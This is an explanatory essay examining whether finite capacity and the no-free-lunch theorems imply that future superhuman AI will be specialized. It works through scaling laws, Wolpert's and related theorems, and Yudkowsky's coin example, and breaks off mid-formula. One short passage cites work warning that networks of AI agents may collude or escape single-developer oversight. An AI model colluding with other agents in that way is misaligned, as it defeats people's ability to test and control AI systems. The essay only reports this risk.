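# Finite capacity and no-free-lunch theorems as arguments for specialized superhuman AI

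## The claim that AI will become specialized again

Artificial intelligence long consisted of narrow systems, with separate programs for playing chess, filtering spam and reading handwriting. General-purpose models have since displaced many of them. A single model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude can translate, write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Some writers argue, in essays, forum posts and at least one academic paper, that specialized systems will displace general ones again. They reason that no learner is best at everything and that finite memory and computing power force a choice between breadth and depth, so the strongest future systems will each be strong at something in particular. The usual reply is that the tasks people care about have enough in common for one large model to keep leading at most of them.

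### Parameters, loss and compute

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train the model, a computer runs it on many examples, measures the error, and repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token.

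Loss measures a model's prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth, and zero if the model was certain. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all the text's tokens, which some writers call log-perplexity.

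Developers call this first stage pretraining. They then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and only indirectly how well the finished product does a job.

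The compute budget is the total amount of calculation available for training or running a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust its parameters. Training a model with one billion parameters on twenty billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If the budget is fixed, a model with more parameters has to be trained on less text, and it also needs more computation each time someone uses it.

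The same researchers trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve. Where neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, it followed a power of model size:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position, and $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as $N$ grows. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, and increasing them tenfold cuts it by about 16 percent. Halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters, if the curve held that far.

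A pure power law cannot hold forever, since no model predicts text perfectly. A common textbook form therefore adds a floor, $L(N) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes such laws as local empirical fits, with slopes that differ between regimes, and warns against reading them as universal theorems. It also distinguishes data-limited models, which have more parameters than their text can train properly, from capacity-limited models, which have too few parameters for their text and gain little from further examples because they have no room for what those examples contain. The case for specialists depends mostly on capacity in this sense, which is how much a model with a fixed number of parameters can store and compute.

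### General models and specialists

A general model is one trained system that people use for many unrelated tasks. A specialist is a system trained or tuned for one task or a narrow group of tasks. The usual example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose both its architecture and its training data for that problem. Specialists can also start from general models. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model by continuing its training on radiology reports.

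Pachocki (2026) says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the methods in use harness a single predictor trained on a very large body of data, although a modern AI product can look from outside like a bundle of techniques aimed at separate abilities. Early evidence suggested that such a predictor would be broadly useful. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages, then tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher on the new material by a roughly constant amount, but it kept falling in step with the loss on the training material, so improvement on one kind of text carried over to others.

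In a forum exchange under *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, one participant says that frontier models, the most capable of their day, lead at nearly everything. Another replies that they never do so simultaneously, because each task needs its own context (the instructions and documents the user supplies). This is true, and it matters for how people organize work among AI agents. But a model uses the same parameters in every context, so those parameters have to hold all the skills at once.

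### The argument in five premises

No author sets out the whole argument for a return to specialists. Put together from several who state parts of it, it has five premises:

1. No learner is best at every task.
2. Finite resources make skill at one task cost skill at others.
3. General models win today because they are still far from the limit where that cost appears.
4. Superhuman performance brings systems up to the limit.
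5. There specialists win, so many distinct systems result.

This argument relies on the idea of a trade-off frontier. If every system that a given budget could produce were plotted by its skill at protein folding and its skill at laundry folding, the frontier would be the outer edge of the plotted points. Well inside the frontier, a better design improves both skills, so breadth seems to require no sacrifice. On the frontier, any further gain in protein folding reduces skill at laundry folding. The five premises amount to a forecast that AI is now inside the frontier and will reach it.

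Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun (one of the founders of modern neural networks) and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They assert that finite resources impose trade-offs and that no learner is best at everything, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, on which all methods perform equally when averaged over every possible problem. Kevin Kelly had presented the trade-off as an engineering maxim in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), writing that a mind that does everything cannot match specialized agents at what each of them does. Erik Hoel agrees in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, and expects the result to be a "tangled bank" of many intelligences. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rejects LeCun's conclusion but accepts that the theorem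 matters in practice for a finite system, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

The two premises about where the limit lies have much weaker support. None of these writers says that general models lead today because they are far from the limit. The closest is a reader's comment under Hoel's essay, which suggests that humans may be far from the boundary where every gain requires a loss elsewhere. The reader meant this as an objection, because an AI could then become vastly superhuman before any trade-off stopped it. Kelly comes closest to the premise that superhuman systems will reach the limit when he asks whether the maximum of intelligence might be only a short distance above us, but he offers no estimate.

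The prediction that AI will become specialized again depends on these premises, since a general trade-off alone would lead one to expect specialists to be ahead already. The premises are also in tension, because the limit must be high enough not to constrain today's general models but low enough to constrain superhuman systems. The fact that resources are finite does not show that the limit lies in that range.

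*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A general predictor improving at that rate does not seem to be near its limit. However, the test text came entirely from OpenAI's own code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the things developers still tune for gains, and a model trained on more code would do better on this test even if it had become worse at, say, law or Portuguese. The results are good evidence that there was room to improve at predicting code, but they don't show whether breadth has begun to reduce performance.

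Eric Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence*, in AI Prospects, offers a rival explanation of why general models lead. Drexler expects specialized models to return, but he attributes their weak showing so far to the human work they require. Someone has to know where a specialized model would help, choose its data and judge its output, and the people who know cardiology rarely know machine learning. Someone also has to pass work between the models. Training one big model on everything avoided this work, because capital was cheaper than expertise and coordination. Drexler thinks AI assistance is now reducing both kinds of work. If he is right, specialized models could return even if general models never reach a capacity limit, and their return would not depend on AI reaching superhuman performance.

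### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue against "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as a goal, though much of the field has adopted it. Many definitions of AGI take humans as the model of generality, but Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best chess player ever, and an ordinary chess program beats him easily. On this view, people are good at the things evolution prepared them for, and seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive what they lack.

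The paper then argues that any research goal should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that each existing definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. Its argument for specialists is about feasibility. If a finite amount of energy is spread over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on that set. The arithmetic is correct, but no one is building a system for infinitely many tasks. The calculation also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with any other, whereas learning algebra, for example, helps with physics.

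Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and can do harm ("negative transfer") when they compete for the model's capacity or push its parameters in conflicting directions. The argument for specialization therefore depends largely on which happens more often as models improve. On this question, the paper offers analogies (organisms adapted to a niche, firms in a market) and the example of AlphaFold. AlphaFold shows how much a concentrated effort can achieve, but without a comparison to a general model given the same parameters, data or compute, we can't tell how much of its success came from specialization.

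They also make an exception that partly weakens their thesis. They say a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably not match a protein specialist unless it specializes internally. Many current models do something similar by routing each query through only some of their parameters. A model built that way would confirm the paper's view of how intelligence works, but it would still be a single model, from one company, doing everything.

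In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, reasoning that the list of possible skills is endless and nobody could test them one at a time. They do not fix which tasks count as useful, and they describe no standard test of speed, which would have to specify how much data and compute the learner gets and what it knows beforehand. SAI also fits awkwardly with the case for specialization, because a single learner that could turn itself into whatever expert was needed would satisfy the definition. They doubt, however, that one architecture will be enough, and expect adaptation to need a diversity of models.

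### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the dispute arises because people switch between three claims without saying so: that no system is best at everything, that a specialist beats a general model with equal resources on the specialist's own task, and that specialists will replace general models in practice.

One system could be best at every task people want done, even if no system is best at every possible problem. The problems on which other systems do better might all be ones that never come up.

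A weak form of the equal-resource claim is almost trivially true. If we could choose the highest scorer on proteins from all possible models with a given number of parameters, no general model of that size could beat it, because the general models were among the candidates. But a general model could tie, and the argument doesn't show how large any gap would be. It also concerns the best possible model, whereas developers can only use the best one that training finds. When data is scarce, training on other tasks may help them find a better one. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* argues that even if someone could build a better specialist than any given general algorithm with the same resources, the specialist might be only slightly better, and giving the general system more resources can shrink the difference. Some tasks also have a ceiling, since no system can do arithmetic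 more accurately than always getting it right. A commenter replies that a chess program with a stored table of good openings has a large advantage for the same computation, and no program can store such a table for every possible game.

Whether specialists displace general models depends on prices and habits as well as skill. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a frontier model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper and good enough. A specialist can therefore win customers even if it is worse than the general model. Conversely, a firm will keep a general model that is slightly worse at the job it needs done if building a specialist costs more than the improvement is worth. Evidence about whether specialists outperform general models given equal resources does not by itself settle which ones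 people will use.

### One dominant system or many

The outcome matters because, as Tomašev and colleagues argue, researchers have designed most AI safety methods for a single powerful system. If one developer builds such a system first, it can test the system, examine its aims and add safeguards before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it plausible that general ability will instead appear first in a "patchwork AGI", a network of narrower agents that hand tasks to one another. For example, one agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend, and together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. Such a network may have no clear moment of arrival and no single developer responsible for it. Its agents may also collude or fail to coordinate in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal.

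Drexler is more hopeful about such arrangements because people can inspect and restrict separate components with defined interfaces more easily than one opaque model. He adds, however, that a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources. Tomašev and colleagues note that the many agents in a network may be copies of a single base model, in which case one general model would underlie the whole patchwork.

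## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems to support the premise that no learner is best at every task. These theorems differ in their assumptions and in the strength of their conclusions. Three matter most here: David Wolpert's 1996 theorem about learning from examples, Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 theorem about search, and a theorem in a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David.

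All three treat a task as a function, a rule that assigns one correct output to each possible input. Spam filtering, for instance, is a function from emails to the labels "spam" and "not spam". With two labels, eight inputs allow 2⁸, or 256, different functions, and three hundred inputs allow more functions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Wolpert's theorem on learning

A learner, in this setting, is any fixed rule that takes labelled examples and returns a prediction for every other input. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners only on inputs absent from the training examples, and scored each prediction as right or wrong. He then averaged over all possible functions, giving each the same weight. On that average all learners have the same error. With two possible labels it is one half:

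$$\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{f}\mathrm{err}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all $2^n$ functions, and $\mathrm{err}(A,f)$ is the share of unseen inputs that learner $A$ gets wrong when $f$ is the true function. The right-hand side does not depend on $A$, so a neural network has the same average error as a coin toss.

The proof works by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. These three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of bowl, 000 to 111, and the learner has to predict which kinds are tasty (1) and which are not (0). Suppose it has the labels of every kind except 110 and 111. Of the 256 functions that assign a label to each kind, four fit those six labels, one for each way of labelling the last two kinds.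 The table shows how two learners do on these four functions. One predicts that neither of the last two kinds is tasty, and the other predicts that only 111 is.

| True label of 110 | True label of 111 | Errors if the learner predicts 0, 0 | Errors if the learner predicts 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

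Each learner predicts both unseen labels correctly for one of the four functions, one label correctly for two, and neither for the remaining one. The other two possible predictions give the same counts, but for different functions. So the average error is one half however the learner arrived at its prediction. There are 64 possible ways to label the six known inputs, and each leaves four functions that fit, so the average error over all 256 functions is also one half. The same result holds for any number of known labels as long as some inputs are unseen, because the functions that fit the examples divide evenly between the possible labels of each unseen input.

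*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count for any number of outputs. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ inputs observed, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those assign a given output to a given unseen input. A guess is therefore right for one in $k$ of the functions that fit. In the paper's example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner knows that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Most people would guess that $f(0)=0$. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and only one in nineteen of them has $f(0)=0$. Just as many have $f(0)=9$, including the function that gives the remainder when $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19. The observations fit both this function and $f(x)=x$, so the preference for $f(x)=x$ comes from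 the person guessing. Such a preference is an inductive bias, the set of assumptions that leads a learner to favor some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

Wolpert applied the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. The user holds back part of the training data, tests each candidate method on that part, and keeps the one with the smallest error. "Anti-cross-validation" instead keeps the one with the largest error. Averaged over all functions, the two procedures do equally well on unseen inputs.

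Experience of other tasks doesn't help either when performance is averaged this way. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a learner that has seen several functions in full and must predict the next one. The counting argument for single functions also applies to sequences of functions. If every sequence has equal weight, the earlier functions carry no information about the next. So on unseen inputs there is neither positive transfer (a gain on one task from training on another) nor interference (a loss). A model trained on a thousand tasks performs the same, on average, as a model trained on one task or none.

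### What the average assumes

Wolpert's result depends on right-or-wrong scoring. In a working-paper version, Wolpert notes that under other measures, such as squared error, some learners do beat others on average. If a label is 0 or 1 with equal frequency, a definite guess has an average squared error of one half, while a learner that always answers 0.5 has an error of one quarter. The same is true of the logarithmic loss used to train language models. A model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on every unseen input. One that gives its favored label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, which averages about 1.20 over all functions. The learner with the best average is therefore the one that always gives both labels equal probability, which lends little support to the case for specialists.

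The equal weighting of functions has drawn more criticism. If every function is equally likely, the unseen labels are as uncertain after a million examples as before the first, so using this weighting to describe the world assumes that nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis that calls this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is not very surprising that all learners perform equally well in such a universe.

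Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers another weighting has to justify it, and that among all possible weightings, as many favor learner A over learner B as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the assumption at a higher level, because it counts all weightings equally, and that whoever proposes the uniform average must justify it. I think their argument is stronger on the claim that "all learners are equivalent". Wolpert's later position is milder. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and for proving results about non-uniform distributions, with no direct assumption about which problems occur.

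A weaker statement holds without any averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. Some learners can still be better than others. The two also cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones, where for every computable method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other cases too, so no computable method is best.

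Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates Wolpert's theorem with a picture that resembles the case for specialists. It plots the performance of two classifiers over all possible data distributions. The general-purpose classifier is moderately good everywhere, while the specialized one has a high peak over a few distributions and is worse on the rest. The areas under the two curves are equal. But many other shapes have the same area, including a single curve with high peaks over protein folding, chess and medical diagnosis, offset by poor results on patternless functions. In the oatmeal example, no learner that gives definite answers from the same six labels can have a flat curve. Every such learner is perfect on 64 of the 256 functions, half right on 128 and entirely wrong on 64. The learners differ only in which functions fall into each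 group.

### The theorem about search

Wolpert and Macready's theorem is about search. For example, an engineer might have a finite list of candidate wing designs and a simulator that returns a score for each. The task is again a function, from designs to scores, but now the aim is to find a good design quickly, and the searcher chooses which designs to test. A search method picks the next design based on the scores so far. The theorem covers methods that never test the same design twice and know nothing about the function except the scores already returned.

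Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it as follows. For any two such methods $a$ and $b$, any number of tests $m$, any way $c$ of measuring performance from the scores found, and any value $v$ of that measure,

$$\sum_{f}\delta\big(v,\,c(Y(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_{f}\delta\big(v,\,c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

Here $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of scores that method $a$ finds in its first $m$ tests on function $f$, and $\delta$ equals 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation therefore counts the functions on which a method's performance is exactly $v$. The counts are equal for every $v$, so the two methods have the same average performance.

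This holds for the same reason as Wolpert's theorem. The functions that fit the scores so far divide evenly among the possible scores for whichever design a method tests next. So every list of $m$ scores comes from the same number of functions, whatever order the method follows. Averaged over all possible functions, moving steadily towards better designs works no better than testing designs at random or deliberately moving towards worse ones.

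The ban on repeats excludes many popular methods, including evolutionary algorithms in their usual form, because they sometimes test a candidate again. Igel and Toussaint point out that such a method can meet the condition by keeping a record of past tests. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the equality fails without this record, because a method that retests candidates does worse than one that doesn't.

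If $n$ of $|X|$ candidates are good enough, and every arrangement of the good ones is equally likely, any search method that never repeats a test needs on average $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ tests to find a good one. With a million candidates, that is about 500,000 tests if only one is good and about 999 if a thousand are.

### When the search theorem holds

The theorem does not require averaging over all functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that the equality holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the outputs of any function in the set among its inputs always produces a function in the set.

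Igel and Toussaint give a small example with two-bit inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. The inputs can be pictured as four boxes, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, where an output of 1 means that the box contains a coin. Four functions put a coin in exactly one box. Moving the coin to another box always gives another of these four functions, so the set is closed. Adding a fifth function, with coins in both 00 and 01, produces a set that is not closed, because swapping the contents of 01 and 10 would put coins in 00 and 10, and that function is not in the set. The table shows how many boxes two searchers open to find a coin, one starting at 00 and working upward, the other starting at 11 and working downward.

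| Boxes with a coin | Opened, starting at 00 | Opened, starting at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 4 |
| 01 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 |
| *Average over these four* | *2.5* | *2.5* |
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 3 |
| *Average over all five* | *2.2* | *2.6* |

The two searchers tie on the closed set, as would any other searcher who opened each box at most once. Adding the fifth function makes coins more common at one end of the row, so a searcher who starts at that end has an advantage. Adding the five other ways of placing two coins would close the set again and remove the advantage.

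Closed sets are very rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted them. Shuffling never changes how many times each output occurs, and any function can be shuffled into any other with the same number of each. A closed set must therefore contain all the functions with a given number of coins or none of them. With four boxes the number of coins runs from 0 to 4, so there are five such groups to include or leave out. That makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets, out of 65,535 non-empty sets of functions. In general the number is

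$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1$$

for $|X|$ inputs and $|Y|$ outputs. With three-bit inputs, as in the oatmeal example, it gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, a fraction of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

This alone does not show that the theorem is irrelevant. The count treats every set of functions as equally likely to matter, so it is open to the same objection as Wolpert's equal weighting of functions. Whether the problems people work on form a closed set depends on which problems they are. If a set is not closed, we know only that at least two methods differ on some measure of performance. The difference may be tiny, so Igel and Toussaint speak of a "free appetizer" instead of a free lunch.

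They also extended the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. The equality then holds exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other are equally probable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this condition block uniformity and derives both earlier versions from it, then goes on to weight functions by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces them). In the example with boxes, the equality can hold even if one coin is far more likely than two, but a single coin has to be equally likely in every box. If coins turn up more often in 00, a searcher who knows this can beat one who doesn't.

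### The textbook theorem

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a result about a single task rather than an average. It applies to any learner for tasks with two labels that gets $m$ random training examples, where $m$ is less than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a task, consisting of a function and a distribution of inputs, on which some predictor makes no errors but the learner's predictor has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the examples. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) writes out the full argument for a proof-checking program, which confirmed both constants.

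Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one counts errors on all inputs, including those the learner has seen. The proof starts from a set of $2m$ equally likely inputs, of which the learner sees at most half. For each unseen input, the possible functions can be grouped into pairs that differ only on that input, so any prediction there is right for one function in the pair and wrong for the other. Averaged over all functions, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs. Since these make up at least half of the total, its average error is at least 1/4. Its error must then be at least 1/4 on at least one function, and that function is the task on which the learner fails.

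The constants 1/8 and 1/7 follow from the lower bound of 1/4 on the expected error. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, a learner whose error is 1/8 or more with probability $p$ has an expected error of at most $p + (1-p)/8$. For this to reach 1/4, $p$ must be at least 1/7. The lower bound on the expected error rises as the learner sees a smaller share of the inputs. If it sees fewer than one input in $k$, its expected error on some task is at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2k}$, which is 0.45 for $k = 10$.

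Under this theorem, every learner fails on some task, but no single task makes every learner fail. The learner that succeeds where another fails may be an odd specialist. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe one that ignores the examples and always outputs the correct function, which somebody has built into it. Such a learner always exists in principle, but its designer would need to know the answers beforehand, so it shows little about whether a laboratory could train a better protein specialist.

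Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that every learner has to be "specified to some task" and use prior knowledge about it. A learner can be biased in this way without being a specialist, because its prior knowledge can be a long list of functions to consider. Suppose the list contains a million functions, one of which is true, and the learner picks any function on the list that agrees with all its examples. A function that is wrong on more than an eighth of inputs agrees with 150 random examples with probability below (7/8)¹⁵⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance that any such function on the list agrees with all 150 is therefore at most about one in five hundred. The learner would do as well whichever of the million functions were true, so it can handle a million different tasks. With a thousand possible inputs, the theorem still applies, and there is still a task on which the learner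 fails, somewhere among the other 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or so functions.

### Parameters, compute and capability

None of the three proofs depends on the size of the learner. A learner is any rule from examples to predictions, whether a model with a thousand parameters or an infinitely large table. The theorems do not limit computation either. The search theorem measures a method by how many candidates it tests, regardless of how much computation it does between tests. On a closed set, a method that used a century of supercomputer time to choose each box would do no better than one that opened the boxes from left to right. The theorems therefore cannot support the premise that *finite resources* force a system to give up skill at some tasks to gain skill at others, because they apply equally to a learner with infinite resources. Hassabis's concession that the theorem matters in practice for a finite system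 must rest on some other limit.

When a no-free-lunch theorem involves a limited resource, that resource is data. The textbook theorem assumes that the learner has seen less than half of the possible inputs. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a version for cases where some data are much more common than others. The number of examples a learner needs then grows with the exponential of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. This exponential equals $N$ for $N$ equally likely items and is much smaller when a few items dominate. The number of examples needed does not depend on the size of the model, and Suzuki and Wang also prove that arbitrarily large models can generalize well if they have enough data relative to this exponential.

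The theorems also don't take level of ability into account. The count for eight bowls of oatmeal works the same way for a system that outperforms every human chemist, so the theorems give no reason to expect specialists to fall behind now and pull ahead later.

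## Why structured tasks weaken the no-free-lunch argument

In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, argued that general intelligence does not exist. As proof, he cited the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence only makes sense in relation to a particular problem, and that humans are specialized in being human just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses.

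In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, accepted that human intelligence works only in certain kinds of world, but thought the range was very broad. People can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because past experience predicts the future there as well as it does on Earth. Human intelligence would fail in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge was unrelated to earlier ones. An average over all possible problems gives nearly all the weight to such patternless universes. A general AI has to work in only one universe, as the introductory site AISafety.info points out, and ours has a great deal of structure.

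### Predicting a coin

Yudkowsky made the point precise with a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes only that the coin has some fixed frequency of heads and that every frequency is equally likely beforehand. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

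This is one half before any flips, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails.

The table compares these two with a predictor that always outputs 0.5, by total loss in bits over 200 flips. A flip adds one bit to the loss if the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, and nothing if it gave that outcome a probability of 1.

| The 200 flips | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
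|---|---|---|---|
| 146 heads (73 percent), no pattern | 200 | 168 | 172 |
| 14 heads (7 percent), no pattern | 200 | 358 | 78 |
| 100 heads, no pattern | 200 | 234 | 204 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 200 | 282 | 188 |

The fixed guess of 0.73 is specialized for one coin. On that coin, it beats Laplace's rule by about 4 bits over 200 flips, nearly all of them gained early, before the rule has seen enough flips to estimate the coin's bias well. On the 7-percent coin, it loses to the rule by 280 bits. Laplace's rule, in turn, misses the pattern in the last row. It learns that a third of the flips are heads but cannot use their order, whereas a person would notice the repetition after a few rounds and predict the rest almost perfectly.

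Solomonoff induction is more general still. It predicts by a weighted vote of all the computer programs whose output matches the sequence so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If a 50-bit program generates the sequence, the total loss is at most about 50 bits, however long the sequence runs. The procedure serves as a theoretical ideal because no computer can carry it out in full, since no general method can tell which programs will ever produce any output.

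The fixed guess, Laplace's rule, a person and Solomonoff induction thus form an order of generality. Each does well on a wider range of patterns than the one before, but slightly worse where the narrower predictor was already right. This order holds only if there are patterns to learn. Averaged over all $2^{200}$ possible sequences, the best of the three predictors in the table is the one that always predicts 0.5. Laplace's rule does about 3 bits worse out of 200, but it saves 122 bits on the 7-percent coin. The alternative is to learn nothing, which in the example from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) means thinking a green sky as likely tomorrow as a blue one after a thousand years of blue skies.

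Yudkowsky also used the coin to show that a learner can have a specialist's prior knowledge and still be able to learn something else. Chollet had argued that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail, because evolution built assumptions about hands and a moving head into it. Such a brain might resemble the fixed guess of 0.73, or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That second learner also starts at 0.73, but after a thousand flips of the coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, its estimate would be down to about 0.13 and still falling.

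### What generality costs in prediction

A general predictor can also be a mixture of specialists. Suppose there are $M$ of them, each of which gives a probability to every possible next symbol. The mixture starts by trusting all of them equally and predicts with their weighted average. After each symbol it multiplies each specialist's weight by the probability that specialist had given to what actually came next. Ebtekar and colleagues set out the standard bound on what this costs. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence $x$ is the average of the specialists' probabilities, so it is at least $1/M$ of the best one's:

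$$\xi(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nu_i(x)\ \ge\ \frac{\nu_{\text{best}}(x)}{M}$$

Here $\xi$ is the mixture and $\nu_i$ is specialist $i$. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the best specialist's by at most $\log_2 M$ bits. For a million specialists, that is about 20 bits, or a negligible 0.00002 bits per token over a text of a million tokens. With the three predictors in the table and a fourth that always predicts the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails, the excess is at most 2 bits. The mixture's total loss would then be at most 170, 80, 202 and 2 bits on the four rows, even if it isn't given the type of coin in advance.

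The bound compares the mixture with the single specialist that is best for the whole sequence. A user who keeps changing the subject needs a different specialist each time, and the mixture may incur up to 20 bits of extra loss on every new task, but on tasks a thousand tokens long this is only 0.02 bits per token.

The larger omission is computation. Someone has to build the million specialists, and a computer has to run all of them at every step, which takes a million times the work of running one. The bound therefore does not compare a general system with a specialist given the same compute. It shows that generality requires little extra data, but not how much extra computation it requires. Ebtekar and colleagues note that systematically enlarging the mixture can drastically increase the computation, and they do not try to solve the trade-off between computing time and the amount of data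 a learner needs.

Setting computation aside, they prove a stronger result about where a specialist's advantage can come from. They give Solomonoff induction access to background information, such as a snapshot of the web. A rival predictor's advantage over it, measured in bits, is then at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the background information lacks, plus a constant. A model that has seen a hospital's private records may well predict them better than a general system that hasn't. But the advantage comes from the records, and the general system would gain it too if the hospital shared them. Real systems have limited computation, so a real specialist might also predict better by using its computation more effectively, but that possibility is unrelated to no-free-lunch theorems.

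### Evidence that real data have structure

Yudkowsky assumes that the world has patterns a single learner can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to show this for the datasets and models that people use. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A structured object can be produced by a program shorter than itself, which is almost never true of a random object. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because there are far fewer short programs than strings.

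They turned this count into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take $n$ examples and give each a label at random from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

$$\ln C-\ell\ \le\ \frac{k+2\log_2 k+\log_2(1/\delta)+c}{n}\,\ln 2$$

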